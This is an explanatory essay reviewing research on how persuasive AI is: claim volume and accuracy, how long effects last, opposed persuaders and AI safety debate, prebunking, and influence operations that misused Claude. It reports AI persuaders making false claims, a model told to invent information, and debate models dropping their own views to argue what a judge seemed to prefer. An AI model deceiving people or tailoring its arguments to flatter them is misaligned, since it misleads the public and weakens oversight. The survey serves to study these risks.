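The researchers think the important feature of all this text is how many *fact-checkable claims* it contains, meaning statements that can be checked against evidence. The limits on length and speed reduced these from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in attitude shift. People also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, but only six or seven points lower on how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those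 who relied on facts.

An earlier and larger study supports this explanation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Providing a lot of information worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Using personal details about the listener added less than half a point. Each additional claim was associated with an average increase of 0.30 points.

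Other results fit less well. The limits in the expert study changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it's unclear which one mattered. The coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, judging by their reported improvement, yet they tied with a restricted AI that made 12.

Chen and colleagues also found that telling models to use information slightly improved the results of Claude and Grok, but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In their conversations, sources and numbers were not clearly linked to larger changes of opinion, but suggestions for action, such as calling a state representative, were strongly linked to them. This could be because the AI made such suggestions mostly to people who were already changing their minds. The evidence that throughput matters is strong, but it is less certain that the number of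 claims is the reason.

### True and false claims

An AI that makes dozens of claims in a few minutes will get some wrong. In the *Levers* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professionals. The methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that an AI asked for a huge number of facts will eventually run out of good ones.

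False claims were not more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Falsehoods also didn't seem to hurt a persuader. In the expert study, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in attitude shift, while the total number of claims accounted for 89%. Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how much people felt their partner had lied.

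This gives a small advantage to an actor that is willing to deceive. An honest rival with an equally good AI has fewer claims to choose from. That matters little if the rival has plenty of good arguments that are also true, but it could matter a great deal if its case is weak. The deception need not be deliberate. Lin and colleagues told their models to stay factual, yet Vargiu and Nai report that the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

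### Opinions and actions

People can be persuaded to agree with something without acting on it. In the fourth experiment of the expert study, 18 canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers' company had collected more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each potential donor could give any part of a £1 bonus.

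On average, people who spoke to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who spoke to the AI gave about 21 pence more. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice. It persuaded more people to give, but most of its advantage came from larger donations.

Results for petitions are similar. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could persuade people in Britain to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another.

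Conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. Neither was distinguishable from zero. The information strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the AI combine several techniques, such as asking people to plan when and how they would act and building up from small commitments to larger ones, raised it by 23.7 points.

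A correlation would have been hard to detect in the second experiment, because it tested only eight strategies, whose effects on signing were all within 7.5 points of each other. Still, the AI seems to have changed opinions and gained signatures among different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had already supported it. A persuader who needs crowds or donations may therefore gain more by finding inactive supporters than by converting opponents.

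### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, all participants in the expert study were invited back. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the same statements again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Shift straight after the conversation | Shift 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The human persuaders' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points, but it had lost about six-sevenths of its effect. In the charity experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people another £1 after about four and a half months and could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on how much people donated.

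Studies with a shorter delay found that more of the effect remained. About 40% was left after a month in the *Levers* experiments, and about a third in Lin and colleagues' American study. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% every month, nothing measurable would have remained after ten months. The part that survives the first few weeks therefore seems to fade more slowly, although these studies used different models and topics.

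For a campaign in the last week before a vote, the immediate effect is what matters. Keeping a population's preferences changed for years would take either repeated conversations or a hard-to-reverse decision made while the effect lasts. None of these studies tested whether the effects of conversations repeated over many months would accumulate or whether people would stop listening.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

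An AI can be more persuasive than every human in an experiment and still fail to convince most people. An average shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale is large by the standards of political campaigns, but an AI that produces it is still far from able to convince anyone of anything.

Older models had no clear lead over people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies that compared messages written by AI and by humans, and found a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In the *Levers* experiments, by contrast, talking with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Some of the apparent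 progress since the older studies may therefore come from using conversations instead of single messages.

Chen and colleagues' two surveys, in August and November 2025, allow a more direct comparison of older and newer models. Grok 4 was included in both, so it can serve as a common baseline. The table shows how many percentage points ahead of Grok 4 each model was on the minimum wage.

| Developer | Model in August | Lead over Grok 4 | Model in November | Lead over Grok 4 |
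|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 | Gemini 3 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | −1.0 | GPT-5 | 3.8 |

Models from all three developers improved on Grok 4, but each gain has a margin of error of about five points. The surveys also differed. In August the AI argued only against a higher minimum wage, while in November it argued both sides. The figures are compatible with either steady improvement or hardly any.

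Larger models are more persuasive, but the gains are slow. The *Levers* study estimates that using ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points to the shift in people's opinions. At that rate, doubling a 12-point shift would take roughly 30 million times as much computing power.

Training a model to persuade is much cheaper than making it larger. In one method, a second AI predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and the first AI sent that one. This raised the shift produced by a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, as much as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but given different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the best of the methods they tested would produce a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed,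 and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

Reading speed may also limit an AI that persuades by making many claims. In a seven-turn conversation, the AI in the expert study wrote about 2,000 words, which take eight or nine minutes to read. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. If tripling the number again added another 4 points, the AI would need about 110 claims and 6,000 words to get that gain, and reading them would take about 25 minutes. Few people would read that much, and those who did might not take it in.

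A superintelligence might persuade people better without using more words, by finding better arguments or judging much more accurately which one would move a particular listener. Personal details about the listener added little in the *Levers* experiments, but that shows only that the models of 2024 and 2025 made little use of them. Some theories of communication propose a hard psychological limit to how far anyone can be persuaded, but none of these experiments shows where that limit would be.

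These studies also didn't test persuasion when the stakes are high, such as talking an officer into disobeying an order or a minister into disarming. An official with a career to lose would probably resist far more than a participant deciding what to do with £1.

### Volunteers and everyone else

Nearly all these figures come from people who signed up for paid online surveys. Participants in the expert study earned about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Most voters would not spend that long discussing housing or taxes with a stranger's chatbot. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covered 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, but they also came from crowd-work platforms.

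If 5% of a population held one such conversation, a 13-point shift among them would move the population average by about two-thirds of a point. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will still consume little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that lasting changes in opinion will remain hard to produce at scale. Outside an experiment, people also hear competing messages and can stop reading whenever they like.

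AI can persuade people even when they know it is trying to. Lin and colleagues' participants knew this in advance and still changed their views (Nature Asia, 2025). But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation gave some protection. In the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT corrected misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Hackenburg and colleagues report that labels that only identify a message as AI-generated have not made it less persuasive, so suspicion of an AI's motives may protect people better than knowing that it is an AI.

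The experiments could also underestimate how persuasive AI can be. The persuaders were strangers to the people they spoke to, and messages from friends can be unusually effective. Humans have that advantage for now, but an assistant that someone has relied on for years might earn similar trust.

An AI may also influence people without being told to. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people talk aloud with an AI about feminism. Even the version not told to take a side moved opinions in favour of feminism.

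That experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI keeps its lead over people when both are speaking. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but most people talk at around 150. An AI can't speak much faster than that and still be understood, so it would lose most of its speed advantage.

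## What happens when equally able persuaders oppose each other

In nearly every experiment on AI persuasion so far, the persuader had no opponent, though in elections, trials and parliamentary votes there usually is one. If both sides have an equally good persuader, their efforts might cancel out, or each might expose what the other would rather hide. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1980s, mostly by asking what a perfectly rational listener would end up believing.

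### Choosing what a listener sees

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 model of *Bayesian persuasion* shows how one persuader can influence such a listener without lying. The persuader, or sender, decides what evidence to gather. The listener knows how the sender gathered it, sees the result and draws the correct conclusion from it.

In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible from a judge who convicts anyone at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. With no evidence, each defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, so the judge acquits them all. A perfect investigation would bring 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get more with a less accurate investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of these 60 people is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge, reasoning correctly,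 convicts them all, twice the number who are guilty.

Suppose the defence also investigates, looking for alibis, and finds one for every innocent defendant and for nine in ten of the guilty. An alibi is then only weak evidence of innocence, but it is enough to change the judge's decision. Of the 60 people the prosecutor has incriminated, 57 have an alibi, and only 27 of those are guilty, so the judge acquits all 57. The prosecutor can respond by incriminating slightly fewer innocent people, so that the evidence against each defendant outweighs an alibi.

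| Prosecutor's investigation incriminates | Defence's investigation | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty, 30 innocent | None | 60 |
| 30 guilty, 30 innocent | Alibis | 3 |
| 30 guilty, 27 innocent | Alibis | 57 |
| 30 guilty, 0 innocent | Anything | 30 |

Each side can exploit any doubt the other leaves. The prosecutor can guarantee 30 convictions by revealing the truth, and the defence can guarantee 70 acquittals in the same way. The value of this game is therefore 30 convictions, which is the number of guilty defendants.

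### When rivalry brings out the truth

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) proves that this result is typical. When two or more senders have directly opposed aims and can investigate as thoroughly as they like, a single listener with a limited number of options nearly always learns enough to choose the best one. A decision-maker who can add one expert to a panel should therefore pick the one who disagrees most with the others.

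The idea goes back at least to 1986, when Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied senders who can withhold facts but can't lie. They found that a sophisticated listener may not need competition between senders, because the listener can treat silence as a bad sign. Competition doesn't generally protect a naive listener, but it can if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed, since one side will want to reveal whatever the other wants to hide.

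Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) reached nearly the same conclusion as Ravindran and Cui for senders who can tailor their evidence to whatever their rivals find. Ravindran and Cui show that it is enough for each sender to be able to commission its own independent study.

Eloquence makes no difference in these models, because the listener responds only to evidence. A superhuman speaker would have no advantage over an ordinary one who could commission the same studies. The listener must also understand how each side got its evidence, which would be hard for a voter.

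Even for perfectly rational listeners, the result has several exceptions, one of which is when evidence is limited. Ravindran and Cui construct a case in which each sender has only three kinds of evidence to choose from. Either sender alone would leave an undecided listener about 75% sure one way or the other. When they compete, both choose evidence so weak that the listener is never more than about 53% sure. Each needs the listener to reach an exact degree of belief, which even a faint extra clue from the other side can prevent.

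Rivals may also want to hide the same fact. Two airlines compete for passengers, but neither wants to advertise how often planes crash. Ravindran and Cui find that small departures from complete opposition do little harm, but when interests overlap more, adding a competitor can leave the listener with less information. The guarantee also covers fewer cases if the senders choose their evidence in turn instead of at the same time.

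Another exception arises when each sender knows only part of the truth. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, consider two sellers who each know only the quality of their own product, so neither can expose the other's exaggerations. Exaggerating is risky because the buyer trusts the seller's claims less and will prefer the rival when both products are good. But if the products are often both bad and seldom both good, a seller still gains by exaggerating. The buyer can restore honesty by committing in advance to a suitable rule for choosing between them. Rival governments are in the same position as the sellers when they describe their own intentions or secret weapons.

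Even when the truth comes out, it can leave most voters worse off. In an example from Ravindran and Cui, a government plans to build a port in either the north or the south. A northern voter would gain 1 if the port went north and lose 2 if it went south, a southern voter would do the reverse, and a third voter wants the port in either place. If nobody knows the location, the first two vote against the port and defeat it. Once the rival campaigns reveal the location, the one who gains from it votes with the third voter, and the port goes ahead. If both locations were equally likely, the northern and southern voters each lose 0.5 on average compared with having no port.

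### Large effects that cancel

Real voters don't study how campaigns gather their evidence, and many pay little attention to them. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people who follow politics closely hear many messages but reject those that conflict with their loyalties, while people who pay no attention hear almost none. In 1996 he argued that researchers can miss large media effects on opinion because messages from the two sides push in opposite directions.

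Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested opposing messages in 2007. They gave people different *frames*, which are ways of presenting an issue that emphasise one consideration over others. One issue was whether an extremist group should be allowed to rally, which can be framed as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Competition between frames changed their influence but didn't eliminate it, and a frame's quality mattered more than how often people heard it. An actor with the better argument could therefore win against an opponent that repeats a worse one more often.

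In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Contact long before the election could have an effect at first, but the effect faded before people voted.

These experiments measured the effect of adding some of one side's leaflets, calls or visits to a contest that was already under way. If opposing messages simply cancelled each other out, as the results are often taken to show, the additional ones should still have tipped the balance. They didn't, which suggests that voters had already heard enough or that party loyalty had settled the matter. We can't tell from these experiments what would happen if one side stopped campaigning altogether.

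### A sum with two persuaders

A simple calculation shows how large effects could cancel. In the *Levers* experiments described earlier, each additional claim was associated with an average shift of 0.30 points. If every claim had this effect and opposing claims subtracted from each other, a persuader who made 37 claims, as the unrestricted AI did in the expert study, would shift opinion by 11.1 points when unopposed. An opponent who also made 37 claims would reduce the net shift to zero, while one who made 12 would reduce it to 7.5 points.

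The 7.5 figure is probably too high. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to about 12 claims, it did only 4.2 points worse than one that made 37. They plot their results on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount. The last column of the table uses this kind of curve, scaled to match the 4.2-point gap.

| Claims on each side | Net shift at 0.30 points per claim | Net shift if each doubling adds the same amount |
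|---|---|---|
| 37 against 37 | 0 | 0 |
| 37 against 30 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 37 against 12 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| 74 against 37 | 11.1 | 2.6 |

In the last column, only the ratio between the two sides' output matters, as in the contest function. Two persuaders that both double their output stay level, and one that doubles its output alone gains only 2.6 points. A small lead in throughput would then give little advantage.

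Both columns still assume that opposing effects subtract, and there are many reasons why they might not. Some listeners may leave early. If each claim moves a listener 0.30 points and half the listeners leave after the first persuader's 37 claims, that persuader gains 5.5 points on average, even though the second is just as good. Listeners may also choose whom to hear. If half the population talks only to one side's AI and the other half only to its rival's, the two halves end up 22 points further apart, but the average doesn't move, so a pollster who looked only at the average would see no effect from either AI.

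Trust matters too, because people may discount whatever comes from a party they dislike. As Christiano suggested, some ideas may also be easier to accept than others, so two equally skilled persuaders could get different results from the same number of claims.

### AI systems arguing before a judge

Most experiments with two opposed AI persuaders come from AI safety research. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge picks a winner. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so the honest side would usually win.

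In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text they hadn't fully read. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, reported better results. The debaters could read a story that the judge could not see, and the judge could tell which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges reached the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with neither the story nor a debate. AI judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

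That last result matters for a contest between equals because the researchers had improved the debaters on both sides, and the side with the right answer gained more from it. But these questions had a correct answer in a text that both debaters could quote, which is true of few political disputes.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues had four models debate each other on questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They first asked the models for their own answers, and counted an answer as a model's belief if it stayed the same when the question was repeated and reworded. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models were consistent. Each debate had three rounds, with about 200 words per turn, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

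All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But another model, which compared individual arguments without knowing which side the writer believed, rated arguments against the writer's belief as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that models may argue more elaborately against their beliefs, as people sometimes do when they lie, but they aren't sure the comparison applies to AI.

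The persuasive advantage may have a simpler explanation. On the average question, the judge chose the same answer in about 85% of its decisions, whichever models were arguing for it. If the debaters and the judge had picked up similar moral views from similar training data, a model arguing for its own belief would often be arguing for the judge's belief too. Its advantage would then come from the judge already agreeing with it rather than from sincerity.

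When the models spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing. The second speaker could answer the first, which had no chance to reply to the final speech. Equally skilled persuaders would therefore have unequal chances of winning unless they spoke at the same time or took turns going last.

The study also tested one model persuading the judge without an opponent. The judge gave its most common answer in about 78% of these decisions, less often than when two models opposed each other. This is modest evidence that an opponent helps keep a listener near its original view. However, the judge could also question a lone persuader, so the missing opponent was not the only difference between the formats.

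Some contests of this kind have had human listeners. Carro and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Salman Rahman and colleagues had AI systems debate claims about COVID-19 and climate change before people with either mainstream or sceptical views. The study tested whether debate helped people judge factual claims correctly, not how far two campaigns could shift their political opinions. In the large persuasion experiments by Chen, Lin and their colleagues, AI systems argued for opposite sides, but each participant heard only one side.

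No published experiment appears to have put two opposed AI persuaders before the same voter and compared the voter's opinion with a control group's. Researchers could fairly easily do this by randomly assigning people to hear one side, the other side, both or neither. If people who heard both sides ended up with the same opinions as those who heard neither, the effects would have cancelled. Until someone runs such an experiment, we can only assume what 37 claims against 37 would add up to.

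### Whether truth gives one side an edge

An honest persuader has fewer claims to choose from, but it can refute its opponent's false ones. Whether this offsets the disadvantage depends on how refutations affect the audience.

Suppose again that every claim is worth 0.30 points and each side can make 37. If the honest side uses one of its claims to refute a lie, and the refutation only cancels the lie, the honest side gains 0.30 points, the same as it would have gained by making a new claim. Lying therefore doesn't put the dishonest side at a disadvantage. Honesty is an advantage only if a refutation hurts the liar more than the lie helped, for example by making the listener doubt everything else the liar has said.

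Listeners rarely have such doubts on their own. In the expert study, false claims barely made people suspicious, and were as strongly associated as true claims with the feeling of having learned a lot. But nobody was there to point out the errors. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could challenge each other and the judge could see which quotations were real, and the judge usually chose the correct answer.

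Refuting a lie may also take much longer than telling it. Debate researchers worry about *obfuscated arguments*, long chains of reasoning that contain an error neither debater can find. The honest side may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge why. Making both sides more capable doesn't necessarily help, because they can then also build longer arguments. Researchers have proposed forms of debate that could reduce the problem.

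Truth is most likely to help an honest persuader when listeners can check the claims. A false quotation or an invented statistic is easy to expose, but a dishonest forecast of what a rival will do in ten years is much harder to expose, and neither side can prove that liberty matters more than security. If a dispute is mostly about forecasts and values, two equally able persuaders may remain evenly matched even if only one is honest.

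### Listeners with AI on their side

The listener can also use AI, for instance to check claims or to get advance warning of false ones. Such a warning, which psychologists call *prebunking*, presents a weakened form of the false claim together with the reasons to reject it.

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,432 American registered voters just before the 2024 presidential election. OpenAI's GPT-4o delivered the warnings as articles or in conversation. Participants then read two real news articles that spread rumours about ineligible voters or inaccurate voter rolls, and rated their belief in those rumours from 0 to 10.

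The warnings reduced belief by 0.32 points compared with a control group that had read or talked about something else. After the election the difference was still 0.20 points. Without a warning, the articles raised belief by about 0.19 points, so the warnings more than offset their effect. The warnings also reduced belief in rumours on the topic they hadn't covered by almost half a point. They slightly increased trust in the national election, but the increase was no longer distinguishable from zero once people knew who had won.

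Articles seemed to counter the rumours about as well as conversations did, though only about one participant in nine read an article, so the comparison is imprecise. If the result holds, a defender may not need an AI that talks to every citizen. But the attack was weak, because it consisted of two short articles that could not respond to the warning or adapt to the reader. An AI persuader would probably do both, and the defence would have to respond each time the persuader changed its argument.

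Relying on an AI may also leave people less able to defend themselves without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake. Talking to an AI about the items improved their accuracy by 21% on average. But when they judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start.

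The sample was small, and people judged only a few new items in each session, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The researchers had also removed the six news items that their AI misclassified, so participants had an assistant that had judged every remaining item correctly in advance. Nobody would have such an assistant against a capable opponent, who would look for the claims it gets wrong. And if people had become used to its help, an opponent who disabled or corrupted it just before a vote could leave them worse defended than if they had never had it.

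### When the listener is an AI

Officials and companies may increasingly let AI systems read the arguments first, or make minor decisions themselves. In some ways an AI is closer than a person to the ideal listener of the economic models. It can read 74 claims without getting bored, check most of them and consider how each side chose its evidence.

An AI listener may also have weaknesses that people don't. The judge in the study by Carro and colleagues favoured whoever spoke last, so a persuader who knew this could try to get the last word. An opponent with a copy of the listener's model can practise on it until it finds an argument that works. That argument might then persuade every office that uses the same model, whereas a human persuader would have to win over each official separately.

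The models also adapted to their audience. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described the judge as someone whose values conflicted with the model's, and let the model choose which side to argue. The models often abandoned their own position for the one the judge seemed likely to prefer, but rarely did so when they had no description of the judge. An AI listener that reveals its values may therefore receive mostly arguments that agree with them.

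One defence is to consult several AI advisers with different biases. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who asks several medical AI systems which drug to prescribe. Each system favours both the patient's recovery and the products of the company that paid for it. If every drug company has its own system, the biases cancel, because a preference for one company's drug is a preference against the others'. The paper proves that under certain conditions the doctor does as well as with a single, perfectly unbiased adviser.

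The main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' aims comes close to the user's own. This is less demanding than requiring the advisers to oppose each other completely, and no single adviser has to be honest. Collina and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 ethical scenarios, using up to 100 versions of an AI with slightly different instructions. A suitable mixture of the versions came substantially closer than the best single version to the view they were meant to represent.

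In most versions of the theory, the user must know how each adviser will respond in any conversation, which is demanding if the advisers are much more capable. In another version, the user tests all the advisers and then works only with the best. Neither method helps if all the advisers share a bias that the user doesn't. For example, if every medical AI favoured drugs over surgery, combining their advice would not correct the bias.

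### Who supplies the persuaders

Advisers are most likely to share biases when they come from the same company, and the same is true of persuaders. If two campaigns both rent the best available model, they are equally skilled at persuasion, but neither controls the model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass from the users of persuasive AI to its suppliers, even if every user has equal access.

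A supplier could decide which positions its models will argue for. If it refused outright to help a campaign, the campaign would notice and could look for another supplier, though it might not find an equally good model. A supplier could also favour one side by having the model give the other side shorter, slower answers. Similar limits erased the AI's lead over the coached debaters. If voters then asked an assistant from the same company to check what they had heard, the supplier would influence that answer too. Each campaign would normally see only its own conversations, so neither could easily tell that the other had a better persuader.

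## Whether a small actor can change mass opinion in other countries

In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985), two children, Peter Wiggin and his sister Valentine, write political essays on a worldwide computer network, using the names Locke and Demosthenes to hide their age. Governments and the public soon take the essays seriously, and Peter eventually becomes the leader of Earth.

If skill at persuasion were enough, a person, a small firm or a minor state could change what people think in countries where it has no army, party or voters. AI has made this seem less far-fetched. A small actor here means one that owns no large media outlet or platform and can't outspend established campaigns.

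To succeed, a small actor has to reach an audience abroad, hold its attention, persuade it, keep it persuaded and get governments to act on the new opinion. AI already persuades people better than expert humans do, at least in text conversations with paid volunteers. This is only weak evidence about the other steps.

### Fifty million people, fourteen minutes each

Suppose a small actor wants to shift average opinion on some policy by 1 point out of 100 in a country of 50 million people. In the expert study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a typical 14-minute conversation with an AI shifted opinion by 12.9 points at first and by 1.9 points five to ten months later. The table applies these figures to the whole country. It is only an illustration, because it assumes everyone, including children, would respond like a paid participant.

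| Conversations | Share of the population | Average shift at once | Average shift months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 3.9 million | 8% | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 26.3 million | 53% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| 50 million | 100% | 12.9 | 1.9 |

Shifting average opinion by 1 point on the day takes about 3.9 million conversations. For the average to be 1 point higher months later, over half the population must have had one. The effect on each person months later is uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3 points. About 15 million conversations would be enough if the effect is 3.3 points, but if it is 0.4, even talking to the entire country would not be enough.

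If each AI conversation cost ten cents to run, 3.9 million of them would cost about $390,000, which a small firm or a rich individual could afford. Paying canvassers for the same number of hours, at the study's rate of £140 an hour, would cost about £127 million.

But the researchers also paid the listeners about £12 an hour. At that rate, paying listeners would cost about £11 million for 3.9 million conversations and £74 million for 26 million. A covert operation could hardly pay a large part of a country to talk to it, and most people would not stay for 14 minutes unpaid. If the actor messaged everyone and one person in a hundred had the full conversation, average opinion would move by 0.13 points.

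Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is to each of them. An AI that became twice as persuasive would move average opinion by 0.26 points instead of 0.13, while one that got one person in ten to talk to it would move it by 1.3 points without becoming more persuasive.

A superhuman persuader might also be superhuman at winning attention, for example by making funny videos, giving useful advice or being good company. The persuasion experiments provide little evidence of this because their participants had already agreed to take part. Winning more attention could increase a small actor's influence more than better arguments would. But other people would be using AI to compete for the same attention, and 50 million people have a limited number of free hours.

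### What foreign broadcasts and posts have changed

Radio and television signals cross borders unevenly, so researchers have compared places that could receive a foreign station with similar places nearby that could not.

A 2014 study by Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues examined the effect of Serbian public radio on Croatian villages near the border. The two countries had been at peace for about a decade. The stations were broadcasting to Serbs, but Croats listened too, mostly to the non-political programmes. In villages with reception, extreme Croatian nationalists won a few percentage points more of the vote, and graffiti insulting Serbs was more common. A laboratory experiment also found that listening made Croats more hostile to Serbs. Foreign broadcasts therefore changed opinion and votes, but in a direction no Serbian government would have wanted.

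A 2018 study by Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas found that pro-Russian parties and candidates did substantially better in Ukraine's two national elections of 2014 in parts of the north-east where people could receive Russian television. The effect was largest among voters who already leaned towards Russia. It was weaker among strongly pro-Western voters, and to some degree the broadcasts drove them further from Russia.

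Both studies found effects, but the broadcasters were states with established stations, and their neighbours could understand them without translation. AI can now translate for anyone, but it can't give a small actor a station that already has a regular audience.

Social media seemed to offer a way around this. Before the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans to surveys they had answered during the campaign. In the last month of the campaign, the average person's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian posts, and strong Republicans saw the most.

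The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing these tweets and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. They could not rule out small effects, and they studied only one platform. Russian intelligence also stole Democratic Party emails, which American news media then reported at length. If Russia influenced the election, it seems more likely to have done so through the emails than the tweets, because people heard about the emails from outlets they already followed.

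### Operations that use AI

An *influence operation* is an organised and often covert attempt to change opinion in a target population. Its output is the material it produces, its reach is the number of real people who see that material, and its effect is how much it changes their minds. AI has increased output enormously, but there is much less evidence that it has increased reach, and almost none about effect.

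AI companies publish reports on the influence operations they catch, and usually rate each operation on the Breakout Scale. Category One means the content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories, up to Six, mean it spread further. The scale doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. Five of them appear in the table.

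| Operation | Output | Known reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency, targeting six continents | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Little observable engagement | Two |
| Turkish technology firm, targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site | No evidence of spread to real communities | Two |
| Three Iranian state-aligned accounts | Campaign plans, fake personas and posts in several languages | Iranian channels and other platforms | Three |
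| Operator linked to the UAE government, targeting the Muslim Brotherhood and critics of UAE conduct in Sudan | About 300 fake influencer accounts, reports and UN testimony | Several social media platforms | Three |
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Daily radio material and posts | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |

The French agency shows that a large output does not guarantee an audience. It published in about 20 languages and used more than 250 additional accounts to comment on its own stories. It also changed its politics, apparently according to who was paying. It had not yet built a real audience when Anthropic stopped the operation.

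The Turkish firm's own dashboard recorded figures in the millions for one Malaysian official's account. Anthropic couldn't verify them, and one request was for a million artificial views. A client could easily pay for numbers like these and mistake them for real public attention.

The Central African operation reached more people because it had a radio station. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Claude helped one operator write scripts, staff contracts and criteria for dismissing journalists. This saved a great deal of labour, but the audience came from the station Wagner had funded years earlier. Across the nine cases, Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content.

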